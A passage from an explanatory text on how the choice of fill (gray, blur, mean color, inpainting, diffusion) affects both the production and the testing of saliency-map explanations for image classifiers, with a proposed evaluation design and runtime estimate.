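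Testing with a fill that neither explanation used is better still. Blücher and colleagues report results with two such fills for classical inpainting and the mean color. The mean color wins by 0.007 when the test uses training patches and by 0.029 when it uses one image color, although inpainting had the overall lead in the table above. But these fills may favor the mean color, because filling a superpixel with any single color is similar to using the mean color, and training patches, like the mean color, don't depend on the surroundings.

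A study of infilling would therefore need to test explanations with several kinds of fill. For images, it could make maps using gray, blur and two unrelated inpainters, then test them with those four fills, patches from training images, and a third inpainter not used to make any map. The classifier, masks and search should stay the same so that only the fill differs, and the test should remove parts in both orders, most important first and least important first. If the infilled maps scored better only when the test also used an inpainter, their advantage would probably come from the similarity between the explanation and test fills. If they also scored better with gray and training patches, as Agarwal and Nguyen's maps did with gray, the evidence for them would be much stronger.

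Current studies cover parts of this design. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses a blurred background to produce explanations, but tests them with the mean color and with *noisy linear imputation*, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbors and adds noise. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill the gaps when testing explanations of classifiers for tissue images.

Some classifiers can't be tested with inpainted fills. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) studies detectors that distinguish generated images from real ones. Filling part of a real photograph with a diffusion model adds the traces that such a detector detects, so its output could change even if the region was unimportant.

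It would be useful to add a test without any fill. With vision transformers, researchers can do this by dropping tokens. Alternatively, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides synthetic bird images from which researchers can remove individual body parts. The image without the part comes from the same synthetic source as the original, so no generator is needed to fill the gap. Such a test would not depend on any inpainter in the study, although success on artificial birds might not carry over to photographs.

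The full design is practical because testing an explanation takes far fewer fills than producing one. With ten fills per saliency map and three seconds per fill, as in the seal study, testing four maps for each of 100 photographs with one diffusion model would take about three hours and twenty minutes. Producing a single LIME map with the same model would take 50 minutes.
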